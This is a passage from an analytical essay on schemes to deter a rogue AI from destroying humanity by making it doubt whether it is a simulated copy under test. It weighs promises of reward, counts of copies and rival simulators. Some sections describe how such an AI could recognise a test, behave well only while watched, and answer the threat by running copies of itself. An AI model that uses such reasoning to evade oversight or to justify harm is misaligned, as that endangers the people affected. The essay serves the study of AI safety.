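The principle does need rewording, because it favors the most effective promise regardless of cost. Suppose that p and q are equal and H is 1. One promise has a 1% chance of working and costs 0.001% of H, while another has a 1.1% chance and costs 1% of H. Under Nelson's rule, the friendly AI would choose the second, although its advantage after costs is about a tenth as large. The second promise also gives people a thousand times as much reason to break their word in 2050. Under a better rule, the AI would maximize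 q × d × H − p × c, counting only promises that it would keep. Nelson could also keep the explicit first promise as a minimum, so that people would have something definite to check.

### Turchin's appeal to friendly AIs elsewhere

Turchin doubted that the rogue AI would believe in Nelson's friendly AI, and the rogue AI has good reason not to. It came first because the people who wanted a friendly AI failed to build one in time, and it may be able to examine their work and see how far they were from succeeding. If it concludes that they never had a chance, it has no reason to believe the promise, even if Nelson is honest.

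To avoid relying on any particular friendly AI, Turchin addressed his text to every friendly AI that might read it. He asked each to use a small part of its resources to simulate the most likely rogue AIs in very large numbers. A single friendly AI anywhere in the universe would be enough. He also expected some rogue AIs that imitate friendly ones to adopt the commitment and simulate other rogue AIs, which would spread the practice.

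He thought friendly AIs would want to do this because the two sides have very different amounts at stake. A rogue AI gives up perhaps a millionth of its resources by being kind to people, whereas a friendly AI whose main goal is human well-being loses enormously wherever a rogue AI destroys humanity.

In a large enough universe, a friendly AI may be nearly certain to exist somewhere. Turchin's version also gives that AI a possible reason to run the simulations after it has come to power. The rogue AI in Nelson's story never existed, but in Turchin's, real rogue AIs may exist elsewhere with real people at their mercy, so the friendly AI can't conclude that the simulations have no benefit just because its own world is safe. This matters only if the friendly AI treats distant AIs' predictions about it as a reason to act. If it considers only what its simulations cause, they still offer no benefit,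 because they cause nothing in a distant world.

The appeal also has weaknesses. A distant friendly AI will probably never receive Turchin's text, so it would have to come up with the idea independently and then guess what Earth's rogue AI would be like. If aliens built the friendly AI, it might have no special concern for humans, so Turchin relies on it being benevolent towards all sentient beings. Turchin is also only predicting what an unknown AI will do, whereas Nelson made a promise that somebody could keep or break.

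### What the simulations would cost

The resources needed depend first on how many rogue AIs the friendly AI has to re-create. It can't know exactly which one people narrowly avoided, but it doesn't have to try every possibility. It could pick designs at random from those that seemed likely, as long as any real rogue AI would think its own design had a large enough chance of having been picked. The list could still be long, because there are countless numbers that somebody might want an AI to calculate, and a different AI for each.

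Turchin proposes billions of simulations of every plausible design, and thinks an AI controlling a galaxy could run them with a rather small share of its resources. In the earlier example, where the promiser can give up at most 0.2% of H, a billion simulations would be worthwhile only if each took less than two trillionths of H. That might be possible for a civilization with a galaxy's worth of computers. If people waited until then, the simulations would take a smaller share of their resources, but they would also have much longer to change their minds.

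The simulation may raise an ethical problem more serious than its expense. For the copy to believe that it is about to destroy mankind, its world must contain something very like mankind. If the simulated people are detailed enough to have experiences, the friendly AI is creating billions of them for a test. Nelson would end the simulation once the copy attacked, so the nanobots wouldn't kill these people, but the shutdown would end their existence.

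Suppose that ending a simulated life is as bad as ending a real one, and that eight billion people are alive in each world. With the earlier probabilities, the promise saves 0.0006 × 8 billion, or 4.8 million lives on average. A single full simulation ends 0.3 × 8 billion, or 2.4 billion lives on average, which is 500 times as many as the promise saves. Counting future generations could reverse the result, since vastly more people might live later if the real humanity survives. The friendly AI could also keep the simulated world running after the test or give its inhabitants a life elsewhere, though this would raise the financial cost.

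The copy may deserve concern as well. *Being honest with AIs* says that AIs may at some point be moral patients, beings whose interests matter for their own sake. If the copy is one, Nelson would be creating it, hiding its situation from it, and switching it off for acting on desires that its makers' mistakes gave it. Turchin goes further, warning that an AI that fails the test may go to its own "personal hell".

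These objections also make the threat less believable. A friendly AI that cares about every mind it creates may refuse to run the simulations, and a rogue AI can predict that. Schelling held that a threat is too large only if its size makes it hard to believe. Turchin's hell seems too large in this sense, because an AI willing to carry it out would hardly be friendly. A threat to switch off a calculation is much easier to believe.

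If most of the simulated people had no minds, a friendly AI would need less computing power to run the simulation and would have fewer moral concerns about doing so. A rogue AI would then have more reason to expect the friendly AI to keep the promise. Turchin describes "one actor" simulations of this kind, in which only the central character has a detailed mind and everyone else resembles a background character in a video game. However, the rogue AI might detect such a simulation by noticing that the people in it lack minds.

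## Making the AI unsure whether it is the simulated copy

A rogue AI could believe Nelson's promise and still attack if it was sure that it was the original. It would remember people building it in 2040, and it would see no friendly AI. Nelson therefore needs a reason why these memories and observations shouldn't make it sure. Elga gives one in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, in which Dr. Evil's opponents threaten to torture his duplicate.

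### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

Dr. Evil is in a battlestation on the moon when he receives the threat in a message from the Philosophy Defense Force, which never lies. The Force has put the duplicate, called Dup, in a replica of the battlestation. Dup's experiences always match Dr. Evil's, so Dup is reading the same message. The message gives ten minutes to surrender.

Dup has the same memories as Dr. Evil, so he would also be sure that he is Dr. Evil, and he would be wrong. Elga argues that Dr. Evil can trust his memories as a record of what happened to Dr. Evil, but not as proof that he is Dr. Evil. On his view, Dr. Evil can't dismiss the threat by saying he doesn't care what happens to a duplicate, because he might be the duplicate.

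Elga then argues that Dr. Evil should assign a probability of exactly 50% to being Dup. This follows from a principle Elga calls INDIFFERENCE. If people in the same world have experiences that are indistinguishable from the inside, each should think he is equally likely to be any one of them.

The argument for it concerns a man named Al, whom researchers duplicate overnight. They also toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads and no effect on the duplication. Elga makes three claims about what Al should believe when he wakes up:

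1. He should give heads 10%, since waking tells him nothing about the coin.
2. If he learned that he was Al, he should still give heads 10%.
3. If he learned only that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate, he should still give heads 10%.

Suppose "heads, and I am Al" has probability x. By claim 2, "tails, and I am Al" has probability 9x, and by claim 3, "tails, and I am the duplicate" also has probability 9x. The two tails cases add up to 90%, so each has probability 45% and x is 5%. The probability that he is Al is therefore 5% plus 45%, or 50%.

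Most of the dispute is about claim 3. Elga defends it with a variation in which the researchers wake Al if the coin lands heads and the duplicate if it lands tails, and leave the other in a coma. Whoever wakes has exactly the information described in claim 3. If he trusted his memories of being Al, he would be certain that the coin had landed heads, and he would be wrong nine times out of ten.

However, claim 3 comes close to assuming what it is meant to prove. Suppose Al thinks he is 90% likely to be Al, however the coin landed. Then "heads, and I am Al" has a probability of 0.1 × 0.9 = 9%, and "tails, and I am the duplicate" has a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%. If he learns that one of these is true, he should think heads is 50% likely. He would get 10% only if he already thought he was equally likely to be Al or the duplicate.

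In *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, Weatherson (2005) objects that Elga treats not knowing the odds as if it were knowing that they are equal. A roulette player has good reason to give each of the 37 slots the same probability, but nobody has a comparable reason to give a precise probability to a particular copper price twenty years from now (Keynes's example). Weatherson thinks Al's uncertainty about his identity is more like uncertainty about the price of copper. Al could give each identity a range of probabilities, such as 20% to 80%, which treats the two alike without claiming that they are equally likely.

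Weatherson thinks the uncertainty spreads to the coin when Al wakes. He compares this to a gambler who rolls a die to decide which of six horses to back. A friend gives each number one chance in six, but she knows nothing about horses, so her view of the race is vague. When she hears that the gambler has won, she knows the die matched the winning horse, so her view of the roll becomes just as vague.

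He also describes Morgan, who learns that Dr. Evil has made infinitely many duplicates of her and numbered them all. INDIFFERENCE gives every number a probability of zero, although Morgan is certain to have one. A supporter of Elga would have to give up countable additivity, the rule that the probability that one of several separate possibilities is true is the sum of their probabilities, even when there are infinitely many. A friendly AI would make only a finite number of copies, but Weatherson thinks the argument can also work with potential infinities.

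If the AI has a range of probabilities, the effect on Nelson's scheme depends on how the AI handles that range. Suppose it puts s somewhere between 0.01% and 5%, and its break-even probability is 0.1%. Sparing humanity is worth 0.999 throughout the range, while attacking is worth anything from 0.95 to 0.9999. An AI that compares the worst cases will spare humanity, and one that compares the best cases will attack. Another difficulty is that an agent may accept an argument of this kind and still not act on it. Nelson guesses in *Adam Elga on deterrence* that Elga himself wouldn't surrender.

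### A copy in another history

Elga applies his principle only to people in the same possible world, and Nelson's original and copy are never in the same one. Elga calls it "absurd" to claim more broadly that all indistinguishable situations deserve equal probability. That claim would require you to think you are as likely to be a brain in a vat in some other possible world as to be reading this on Earth.

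He thinks it reasonable to be biased against hypotheses under which much of what you believe is false. This bias doesn't apply to Dr. Evil's doubt, because whether he is Dr. Evil or Dup, he is right that the world contains a Dr. Evil on the moon and a Dup in a laboratory. But if Nelson's AI is the copy, it is wrong about the year, which AI came first, and whether the people it is about to kill are the real ones. INDIFFERENCE therefore gives no value for s. The AI first has to estimate how likely each history was, and it can use everything it knows about AI research.

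Elga retells a story by the philosopher Hartry Field in which a maintenance man is dusting brains in vats and notices that they are all receiving their experiences from a program labeled "maintenance man dusts brains in vats". The man now has good reason to wonder whether he is one of those brains. Nelson's message is meant to raise a similar doubt in the AI, but it is weaker evidence than the label, which shows that such brains exist. The message shows only that somebody once intended to make a copy.

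The AI might think that it can settle the question by looking around. Suppose that, beforehand, a friendly AI has a 10% chance of coming first and a rogue AI has a 90% chance, and that there is a 1% chance that people with a friendly AI would keep the promise. There are then three possibilities:

- A rogue AI comes first (90%).
- A friendly AI comes first and people keep the promise (0.1%).
- A friendly AI comes first and people break the promise (9.9%).

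The AI can rule out the possibility that people break the promise, because in that case no AI ever sees what this one is seeing. Its observations are exactly what it would expect in both of the other cases, so the odds between them remain 900 to 1. Seeing that a rogue AI came first doesn't change those odds, because the copy sees the same thing.

Weatherson mentions theories of knowledge that challenge this reasoning. They hold that a person who really has hands has evidence that a brain in a vat lacks, even though neither can tell which it is. An original AI that accepted such a theory could treat what it sees of the real world as decisive evidence that it is not the copy. The copy would reach the same conclusion with equal confidence, and the friendly AI would shut it down.

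A commenter in one online discussion compared the simulation to an all-powerful genie who can fake any evidence. A hypothesis that could explain anything deserves little belief, and it becomes more far-fetched with every detail it has to explain. This is a good objection to a simulator with no known purpose or method. Nelson's simulator is more specific, because it would show the AI only what a real rogue AI would have seen, and it could generate those details from the same laws and history without inventing each one.

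Some AIs may never consider that they might be simulated. Nelson's *Things that could go wrong* includes an AI built to assume that its world is real and one that evolved to act as if it were. He also worried that an AI with limited computing power might use reasoning shortcuts that wrongly reject the possibility of being simulated. For all of these AIs, s is effectively zero. Nelson called them irrational because AIs in this situation would, on average, achieve more of their goals if they took the possibility seriously. It matters whether he meant an average over AIs or over histories, because a single history could contain a thousand copies.

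### How much the number of copies matters

Let p be the chance that a friendly AI comes first, q the chance that a rogue AI does, k the chance that people with a friendly AI keep the promise, and N the number of copies they run. If each copy counts as much as the original, then:

s = pkN / (pkN + q)

With the same illustrative numbers as before, p is 0.1, q is 0.9 and k is 0.01.

| Number of copies (N) | Probability of being a copy (s) |
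|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11% |
| 10 | 1.1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 53% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9% |

One copy is barely enough to pass Nelson's break-even probability of 0.1%, while a thousand copies make the AI more likely than not to be one of them. If the AI thinks the promise is ten times less likely to be kept, the friendly AI can restore s by running ten times as many copies.

This formula relies on the self-indication assumption, the view that an observer should favor histories in proportion to the number of observers they contain in the same position. A history with a thousand copies of an AI about to destroy humanity therefore gets a thousand times the weight it would get with one. Nelson's average also counts each copy separately if it is taken over AIs.

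Under the rival self-sampling assumption, one first gives each history its ordinary probability and only then considers which observer in that history one might be. If the only relevant observers are AIs in exactly this position, then in a history where people keep the promise, all of them are copies, whether there is one or a million. So s does not depend on N and equals pk / (pk + q), or 0.11%.

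Philosophers have not settled on either view, and both have problems. The self-indication assumption implies we should be confident that the universe is full of observers before we look at it. The self-sampling assumption needs a rule for who counts as a relevant observer. If everyone who ever lives counts, a friendly history with trillions of future people could make it very unlikely that a given observer is one of a few copies.

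If both histories actually happen, for example as branches of a quantum multiverse, the original and its copies are parts of one larger reality, as in Elga's case. The AI then has to work out how much weight, or measure, each has. Turchin says measure is roughly the number of copies if there is no quantum multiverse. If there is one, he calls it "a currently unknown way to compare shares of observers".

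Nate Soares argued in the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* that the number of simulations doesn't matter. In his view, a sophisticated AI would care about how much the surviving humans can offer it across all the histories. Matolcsi agreed that such an AI wouldn't care whether people offered ten planets in each of a million simulations or ten million planets in one. But he thought that the first AI to seize power might reason more simply, and that splitting the offer across many simulations would take almost no extra resources, even though the added copies would influence only AIs that count them.

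### Simulating an AI that nobody has met

Since the friendly AI can't know which rogue AI to re-create, it would have to pick designs at random. If there are a million possible designs, a rogue AI might conclude that its own almost certainly wasn't picked.

However, the rogue AI's design was also unlikely to be the one that people accidentally built. Let f be the fraction of the friendly AI's simulations that use a particular design, and r the chance that a real rogue AI would have that design. Then:

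s = pkNf / (pkNf + qr)

If f equals r, they cancel, and s is the same as with only one possible design. With a million equally likely designs, the AI's design gets a millionth of the simulations, but it also had a millionth of the chance of coming first.

Random sampling works less well the more the friendly AI's sample differs from reality. If a design gets a hundredth of the simulations it should, a thousand simulations have the same effect as ten, and s falls from 53% to 1.1%. If the friendly AI overlooks a design completely, the promise won't deter AIs of that design. This is a serious worry because people may be most likely to lose control of the kinds of AI they find hardest to imagine.

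Sampling can make N matter even under the self-sampling assumption. Identical copies still add nothing, but each new draw makes it more likely that a friendly history contains this design at all. With a million designs and a thousand draws, that chance is about one in a thousand, whereas the original had only a one-in-a-million chance of having this design. The AI should then put s at about 53% again, but only if it counts just AIs of exactly its own design as the relevant observers. If it includes all rogue AIs, N has no effect, as before.

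Matolcsi proposes that a friendly civilization avoid having to choose AI designs by simulating whole societies that are about to build powerful AI and seeing what they build. Soares had objected that survivors would have trouble guessing whether the AI in another history wanted paperclips or giant gold obelisks. Matolcsi replies in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* that the simulators don't need to guess. The simulated societies must still make roughly the same mistakes as real ones, however. An AI that understood those mistakes better than the simulators did could notice that it was a type the simulations would rarely produce.

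Another commenter on Matolcsi's post, avturchin, thought such errors would balance out, since a friendly AI's mistaken model of one rogue AI may be an accurate model of another that some other friendly AI has failed to re-create. Random errors could balance in this way, but an error that every friendly AI made would not.

### Seeing through the simulation

A simulation doesn't have to reproduce every atom to fool the AI inside, because the AI has never experienced anything else and doesn't know how much detail a real world should have. The simulators could also edit its memory whenever it became suspicious, although editing a mind that keeps rewriting itself would be hard.

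Nelson relayed a more difficult test that someone using the name gwern0 had emailed him. The AI could use more and more computing power to find out whether its world has a limit. The friendly AI would have to discourage it from trying, supply the computing power or fake the results. Faking would be especially difficult with problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as finding the prime factors of a huge number.

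An imperfect test can be enough for the AI to escape the threat. Suppose there are a thousand copies and a test would expose 99% of them. An AI that finds nothing wrong has to consider only the ten copies the test would miss, so s falls from 53% to 1.1%. If the test would expose 99.99% of them, s falls to about 0.01%, which is too low to deter Nelson's AI.

Matolcsi tries to make the AI decide before it can run such tests. His simulations only have to fool a young AI that is just capable of taking over the world and hasn't yet built much more intelligent successors. To earn its reward, the AI must rewrite itself so that it will never harm the people on Earth, and it must do this before it starts testing whether it is in a simulation. As it later spreads through space, it will become more confident that its world is real, because nobody is likely to simulate so much, but by then it will already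 have rewritten itself. If computer simulations aren't convincing enough, Matolcsi would let life evolve on real planets and watch it with tiny robots.

This arrangement depends on a gap between being able to take over the world and being able to recognize a simulation of it. Nobody knows whether this gap will exist. A rule against testing also can't stop the AI from noticing a flaw in the simulation by chance.

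Turchin suggests nesting simulations and choosing the number of levels at random. An AI that escaped from one level might only have reached the next, where somebody could still be watching it. An AI apparently built in China might really be an American one being tested. He thinks people wouldn't have to build the extra levels, because announcing the possibility would make the AI consider it. But an intelligent AI would give little weight to an announcement that nobody intended to act on.

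Turchin also lists coincidences that might hint at a simulation, such as the Sun and Moon appearing to be the same size in the sky. These can't help an AI decide whether it is the original or Nelson's copy, since a faithful copy of the world would have the same Sun and Moon. Turchin wants the hints to stay weak because an AI that was sure somebody was testing it would only pretend to be kind.

A rogue AI that could recognize Nelson's simulation could behave well inside it and attack in the real world. Several car makers used engine software that worked this way, recognizing emissions tests and reducing pollution only during them. In some safety tests in 2025, language models wrote that the situation looked like a test. An AI could also mistake a real computer system for part of an exercise, and may then attack it more readily because it expects nobody to be harmed.

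Neither kind of behavior shows how an AI would respond to a perfect copy of its world. An AI that spots a test has found some difference between the test and reality, but a perfect copy would have none. An AI that relaxes because it thinks its surroundings are fake has no reason to expect a penalty, whereas Nelson's AI has read exactly what the penalty would be.

### Simulators who want something else

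Even if the AI concludes that it is probably in a simulation, the simulators might not be Nelson's. Michael Vassar raised this in his comments on *Things that could go wrong*. The AI might have reasons unknown to people for thinking another kind of simulation is more likely. It might also see a tiny chance of an infinite reward if it is in the real world, or in some other kind of simulation, and let that chance outweigh everything else. Nelson replied that these were good points but didn't answer them.

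Simulators who would treat the AI the same way whatever it did don't affect its decision. Simulators who would let it keep whatever it took are more of a problem, because it has as much reason to attack in their simulations as in the real world. The worst case is a simulator who makes the opposite promise, to reward an AI that destroys humanity and shut down one that doesn't.

Suppose the AI assigns 1% probability to being in Nelson's kind of simulation and 0.5% to being in the opposite kind, and otherwise expects to be in the real world. Using Nelson's payoffs, attacking is worth 0.985 + 0.005 = 0.990 and sparing humanity is worth 0.999 × 0.995, or about 0.994, so the AI still spares humanity. If both probabilities are 1%, attacking is worth 0.99 and sparing humanity slightly less, so it attacks. When the probabilities are small, the AI spares humanity only if it thinks Nelson's kind is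 more likely than the opposite kind by at least about 0.1 percentage points.

Friendly civilizations would have a clear motive for rewarding AIs that spare people, while it is harder to see why anyone would spend resources rewarding AIs that kill them. Matolcsi thinks that successful descendants of humanity would have at least as much reason as rogue AIs to simulate this moment in history, and probably more. Turchin adds that an AI can spare humanity now and change its mind later, but it can't undo humanity's destruction. Still, this is speculation about the motives of beings nobody has met, and the AI may understand those motives better than people do.

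Turchin doesn't rely only on Nelson's promise. He expects developers to test AIs in simulations for safety anyway, and self-improving AIs to do the same with their successors. He multiplies three probabilities to estimate how likely an AI is to be in such a test:

- It is in a simulation: 0.5.
- The simulation tests its behavior: 0.1.
- The main thing being tested is whether it is violent toward its creators: 0.1.

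The result is 0.5%, which Turchin calls a minimal estimate. It is five times Nelson's break-even probability. Turchin thinks an AI would lose a millionth of its resources by being kind, and 0.5% is 5,000 times that fraction.

He doesn't derive any of the three numbers from evidence. The 0.5 comes from Bostrom's simulation argument, but that argument is also consistent with almost nobody running such simulations. The two values of 0.1 are guesses about the purposes of unknown simulators. If all three numbers were a third as large, the result would be about 0.02%, too low to deter Nelson's AI. If they were a tenth as large, it would be 0.0005%, which is still five times the millionth that Turchin's AI would lose. His conclusion depends much more on the demand being tiny than on the estimate being accurate.

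The estimate also leaves out simulators who make the opposite promise, as well as any copies that the rogue AI might make of itself.

### The measure war

Elga was uncomfortable with his own conclusion because Dr. Evil could also copy himself. Dr. Evil could have prepared for the threat by filling his battlestation with hundreds of brains in vats that shared his experiences and would be tortured if they ever surrendered. When the message arrived, he would have to conclude that he was probably one of those brains and should refuse. The Philosophy Defense Force could have created thousands of brains that would be tortured unless they surrendered, and Dr. Evil could have responded with millions of his own. Elga disliked the idea that the fate of the Earth might depend on this "brain race".

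A referee objected that Dr. Evil knows about the brains only because he remembers making them, and that if he trusts this memory he should also trust that he isn't one of them. Elga answered, as before, that someone with this memory can learn from it that Dr. Evil made the brains, but not that he himself is Dr. Evil.

Turchin thinks that a friendly AI would win the equivalent contest, which he calls a "measure war". It would try to run more simulated copies of each rogue AI than there are free rogue AIs. He argues that a young rogue AI couldn't keep up, because it would have to simulate an entire civilization billions of times. The friendly AI could also save resources by concentrating on the designs most likely to fight back.

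But the rogue AI doesn't have to make its copies while it is young. Lucius Bushnaq, commenting on Matolcsi's post, pointed out that it could wait until it had taken over the universe. It could then run simulations just good enough to fool young AIs, and let the ones that attacked pursue their goals. If it makes M copies of this kind, the formula becomes:

s = pkN / (pkN + q(1 + M))

With the earlier numbers, a thousand friendly simulations give an s of 53% if the rogue AI makes no copies of itself. If it makes 999 copies, s falls back to 0.11%. Bushnaq noted that the rogue AI has a huge resource advantage if humanity was unlikely to win. Here the odds are 900 to 1 in favor of the rogue history, so the friendly AI must run 900 simulations to match each AI in that history.

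Nelson's modest demand removes most of this advantage. To deter his AI, the friendly AI only needs to raise s to 0.1%, which takes about nine simulations for every ten AIs on the other side. The demand also limits how much the rogue AI should be willing to use on a defense. If destroying humanity gains it only a thousandth of its goal, it shouldn't use up more than a thousandth to defend itself. With Turchin's figure, the limit is a millionth. Matolcsi argued that rewarding the copies would take the most resources, and that the rogue AI would struggle to offer more than humans who were willing to give up many planets to save one. That is less of an obstacle when the copies only want to finish calculating C.

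The rogue AI also has to carry out its plan. Once it has destroyed humanity and nobody has shut it down, running the copies uses resources and gains it nothing. Nelson faces the same problem in 2050. An AI that expects to abandon the plan can't use it as a reason to attack. Nelson had considered self-copying in *AIXI Part 3, draft 0.1*, which he later withdrew. The payoffs there are the same as in the coin puzzle, but an AIXI that attacks also plans to copy itself. This plan would make Bob's victory more likely from AIXI's point of view, because his world would contain many more AIXIs. Nelson thought the choice depended on how much shorter a program could be if it had to locate any one of many AIXIs instead of a single one, but he never estimated the difference.

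All of this assumes that the AI counts copies. Under the self-sampling assumption, adding identical copies to a history doesn't make that history more likely, so neither side gains by running more copies than the other.

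## Giving the simulated copy something to lose

An AI that suspects it is in Nelson's simulation has a reason to spare humanity only if it can gain or lose something there. Nelson avoided this difficulty by imagining an AI that wants to calculate a number, C. If the copy works out C in 2050, it gets what it wants, because physical hardware in the friendly AI's world carries out every step, even though the copy believes it is using a computer in 2040.

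Many other goals concern physical things. An AI that wants real paperclips may not care how many it makes in a simulation.

### An AI that cares only about the real world

Donald Hobson objected to an early version of Turchin's text that an AI that values only what happens in the real world would behave as though it were real, even if it suspected that it wasn't. If the AI is the copy, it can't affect the real world, so attacking and sparing humanity are worth the same to it. Its choice matters only if it is the original, and then attacking is better. A participant in an online discussion of Nelson's scheme had made the same argument in 2010 about an AI that wants paperclips.

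The AI could be 99.9% sure that it is the copy and still attack, because its choice makes a difference to it only if it is the original. A more credible promise, a more faithful simulation or a larger number of copies would raise s without changing this AI's decision.

Nelson included a similar case in his 2007 list of failures, an AI whose goals refer to things defined as "outside any simulation". He didn't count this AI among the irrational ones. An AI that ignores simulations because it wants nothing in them isn't making a mistake.

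However, an AI that wants paperclips needn't think this way. It might count anything that looks like a paperclip on its cameras, in which case it would value simulated paperclips as much as real ones, and the simulators could take them away. AIXI is similar because it wants a reward signal, which it receives whether or not the world around it is real.

### Simulated results that count for less

There are also intermediate cases. Let w be the weight that the AI gives to simulated results, where 1 means that they count as much as real ones and 0 means that they count for nothing. Attacking is still worth (1 − s)D. Sparing humanity is worth (1 − s)G + swG, so the AI does it when:

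s/(1 − s) > (D − G)/(wG)

The left-hand side is the odds that the AI is the copy. With Nelson's values of D = 1 and G = 0.999, the break-even probability rises quickly as w falls.

| Weight given to simulated results (w) | Break-even value of s |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 9% |
| 0.001 | 50% |
| 0.0001 | 91% |
| 0 | Unreachable |

If the AI counts copies, the friendly AI can make up for a low weight w by running more of them, unless w is 0. With the chances used earlier (10% for a friendly AI, 90% for a rogue AI and 1% for people keeping the promise), the friendly AI would have to run about 900 copies instead of one if w were 0.001.

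An AI might give simulated results a fractional weight because it is unsure how its goal applies to them. If it thinks there is a one in ten chance that simulated paperclips count, w is about 0.1. It might also care more about worlds that take less information to describe. If each extra bit halves the weight, a simulation that takes ten more bits to describe than the real world has a w of about 0.001. If the AI had already used those ten bits to work out s, including them in w would count them twice.

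### Whether a simulated calculation is a real achievement

Participants in the 2010 discussion disagreed about whether w should be 1 even for Nelson's AI. One argued that a simulation depends on the world that runs it, so an agent that wins in the simulation and loses outside has still lost. On this view, a copy that shared the original's goals would accept its own punishment for the original's sake. Another participant agreed that some AIs might reason this way, but pointed out that Nelson's AI wants only C, so a copy that sacrificed itself would be giving up a genuine calculation.

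The participant who had raised the objection replied that computation is a physical process, and that "computing C" might mean storing the answer in a particular form in a particular medium. The example was Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. People can arrange the cells so that the grid works as a computer, and it seems reasonable to say that a calculation then happens both in the grid and in the machine running it. But the participant thought this only showed how different the simulated AI and the real one were.

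For C, the friendly AI can probably satisfy the stricter definition too. Four hundred digits fit into less than 170 bytes, so the friendly AI could store the answer outside the simulation in whatever form the AI wanted. This would fail only if the AI insisted on a medium the friendly AI couldn't provide, such as a machine the original had built on its own Earth.

Another participant in the discussion illustrated the disagreement with a numerical example. An agent has a 50% chance of being simulated and must decide whether to give in to a threat. If it gives in, it loses 10 if it is real and gains 10 if it is simulated. If it refuses, it gains 50 if it is real and loses 100 if it is simulated. If the agent gives simulated results full weight, giving in is worth 0 on average and refusing is worth −25. If it gives them a weight of 0.001, giving in is worth about −5 and refusing about 25. The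 agent should give in only if the weight is above about 0.55.

The objector answered that the weight depends on the kind of benefit. Pleasure is just as good in a perfect simulation, but an accomplishment may lose its value if someone outside the simulation can rewrite the world at will. An agent that wanted both would need a different weight w for each. Nelson's AI has only one goal, and no simulator can change the digits of C, although it could give the AI the wrong ones.

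Human behavior suggests that w might be low for other minds. In *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012), Nelson observed that people never change their actions because of simulation arguments, and that the reasons for this might apply to many other intelligences, perhaps even all powerful ones. But people might ignore these arguments because they don't know what any simulators want. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi thinks people are probably in a simulation but tentatively concludes that they shouldn't behave differently. He has no clear idea what the simulators expect of people, but a rogue AI could read what he and Nelson expect of it.

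### Goals that the AI can finish

In reply to the paperclip objection, one participant in the 2010 discussion conceded that the AI must have a satiable goal, one it can complete or very nearly complete with limited resources. With an open-ended goal, more resources always bring more success. Whether a goal is satiable is a separate question from whether simulated results count toward it.

| | Simulated results count | Only real results count |
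|---|---|---|
| **Satiable goal** | Calculate C to 400 decimal places | Make ten physical paperclips |
| **Open-ended goal** | Calculate as many digits of pi as possible | Make as many physical paperclips as possible |

Nelson's original promise suits only the AI that wants C. An AI that wants ten physical paperclips gains nothing from simulated ones, so it will attack if attacking makes its success even slightly more certain. An AI that wants digits of pi does gain from a simulation, but it gets only as many digits as the friendly AI is willing to calculate.

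With a satiable goal, G is close to D, and the friendly AI may be able to give the copy everything it wants. With an open-ended goal, D is the value of everything the AI could take. G may be only slightly smaller, but the friendly AI can't afford to give a copy that much, so the copy receives some smaller reward, R. If R already includes any discount for simulated results, the AI spares humanity when:

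s/(1 − s) > (D − G)/R

A small R can lead an AI to act as though it isn't in a simulation, even if it values simulated results as much as real ones. Matolcsi has heard a similar argument about people. If they are in a simulation, they will probably get a server to run on and perhaps a few planets. If they aren't, they could have the whole universe, so they should assume that they aren't. He isn't convinced, because the simulators' universe might be so much larger that even a tiny part of it would be worth more than all of this one.

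Sparing humanity may also lose the AI more than one planet, because the quickest way to expand into space might be to turn the whole Earth into a factory, so sparing it could delay expansion. Matolcsi cites Toby Ord's calculation that each year of delay puts three galaxies permanently out of reach, about one part in five billion of the reachable universe. Allowing for alien civilizations that might claim some of the space first, Matolcsi estimates that the AI would lose at most one part in a hundred million from a year's delay.

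Under the same illustrative chances as before, the rewards to all the copies together must then be worth more than 900 times what the original gives up, however many copies share them. For a delay of one year, that comes to about nine millionths of the reachable universe. Nelson's "Open Promise" of November 2007 capped what people would have to provide at around ten millionths of their future resources. That would barely be enough for one year's delay, and not for two, assuming that people and the rogue AI could reach equally large parts of the universe.

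Nelson recognized this problem in his 2012 list. If the AI values resources in direct proportion to its share of the cosmos, and even a tiny concession carries a significant loss or risk, people may be unable to offer enough to make any cooperation possible.

An AI may accept a small reward even if its goal can never be fully satisfied, as long as each additional planet matters less to it than the last. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* considers an AI with an even chance of taking over the universe. If it valued resources in proportion to their amount, it would want half the universe in return for not trying. A sufficiently risk-averse AI would accept far less, perhaps 10 cents a day.

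The same reasoning applies to Nelson's scheme. In Matolcsi's example, where the AI gives up one planet or receives ten, s had to be above one in eleven. If the AI could take a billion planets and valued them by the square root of their number, s would only need to be above about one in 200,000. The threshold falls because losing one planet out of a billion hardly matters to such an AI, while receiving ten matters a great deal if it would otherwise have none.

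Even a satiable goal can leave the AI with some reason to attack. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* describes an agent that wants a fixed number of paperclips and keeps recounting them, because each count makes it slightly more certain that it has enough. Nelson's AI could likewise use the whole Earth to check C for errors. The post's title also suggests that an agent content with "enough" might turn itself into one that always wants more. A satiable goal may also be too large for the friendly AI to grant, since some finite calculations would need more computing power than any civilization will ever have.

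Matolcsi would ask an AI that wants only to survive or to finish a bounded task to do more than spare people. If a copy built a successor aligned with humanity and handed over power, the simulators would guarantee its survival or the completion of its task. A copy that only spared people would get a 50% chance, and one that attacked would get at most 25%. If the AI put s at 1%, it would do better by handing over power than by only sparing people, as long as the handover added less than about half a percentage point to the original's risk of failure.

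### Rewards and observers outside the simulation

Hobson's objection assumes that a copy can't affect the real world. The objection fails if the simulators pay the copy in the real world, as Matolcsi proposes. An AI that cares only about real paperclips could make them on the ten planets it receives as payment. This should also work for most goals that concern only what happens outside any simulation. The scheme still relies on doubt, because an AI that knew it was the original would know that nobody was going to pay it. The later version, which treats the payment as a bargain between possible AIs, doesn't need this doubt.

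Some goals are hard to satisfy in this way. An AI might want something to happen to the particular people in its own world, and might lose interest on learning that they were actors or had no minds. The simulators might also find its goal abhorrent and have to offer a substitute. Matolcsi imagines an AI that loves hunting foxes. It receives thirty planets instead of ten, but is allowed to hunt only robot foxes that can't feel anything.

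Turchin answers Hobson mainly by appealing to other AIs in the real world. An alien AI, or one built secretly or in another country, might be watching how the rogue AI treats its creators. If the rogue AI destroys them, the observer may refuse to trust it in later dealings. This gives an AI that cares only about real paperclips something to lose, without requiring Nelson's promise or any doubt about being simulated. But the AI must think that observers are likely to exist, that they have something to offer, and that they would hold the destruction of a weaker species against it.

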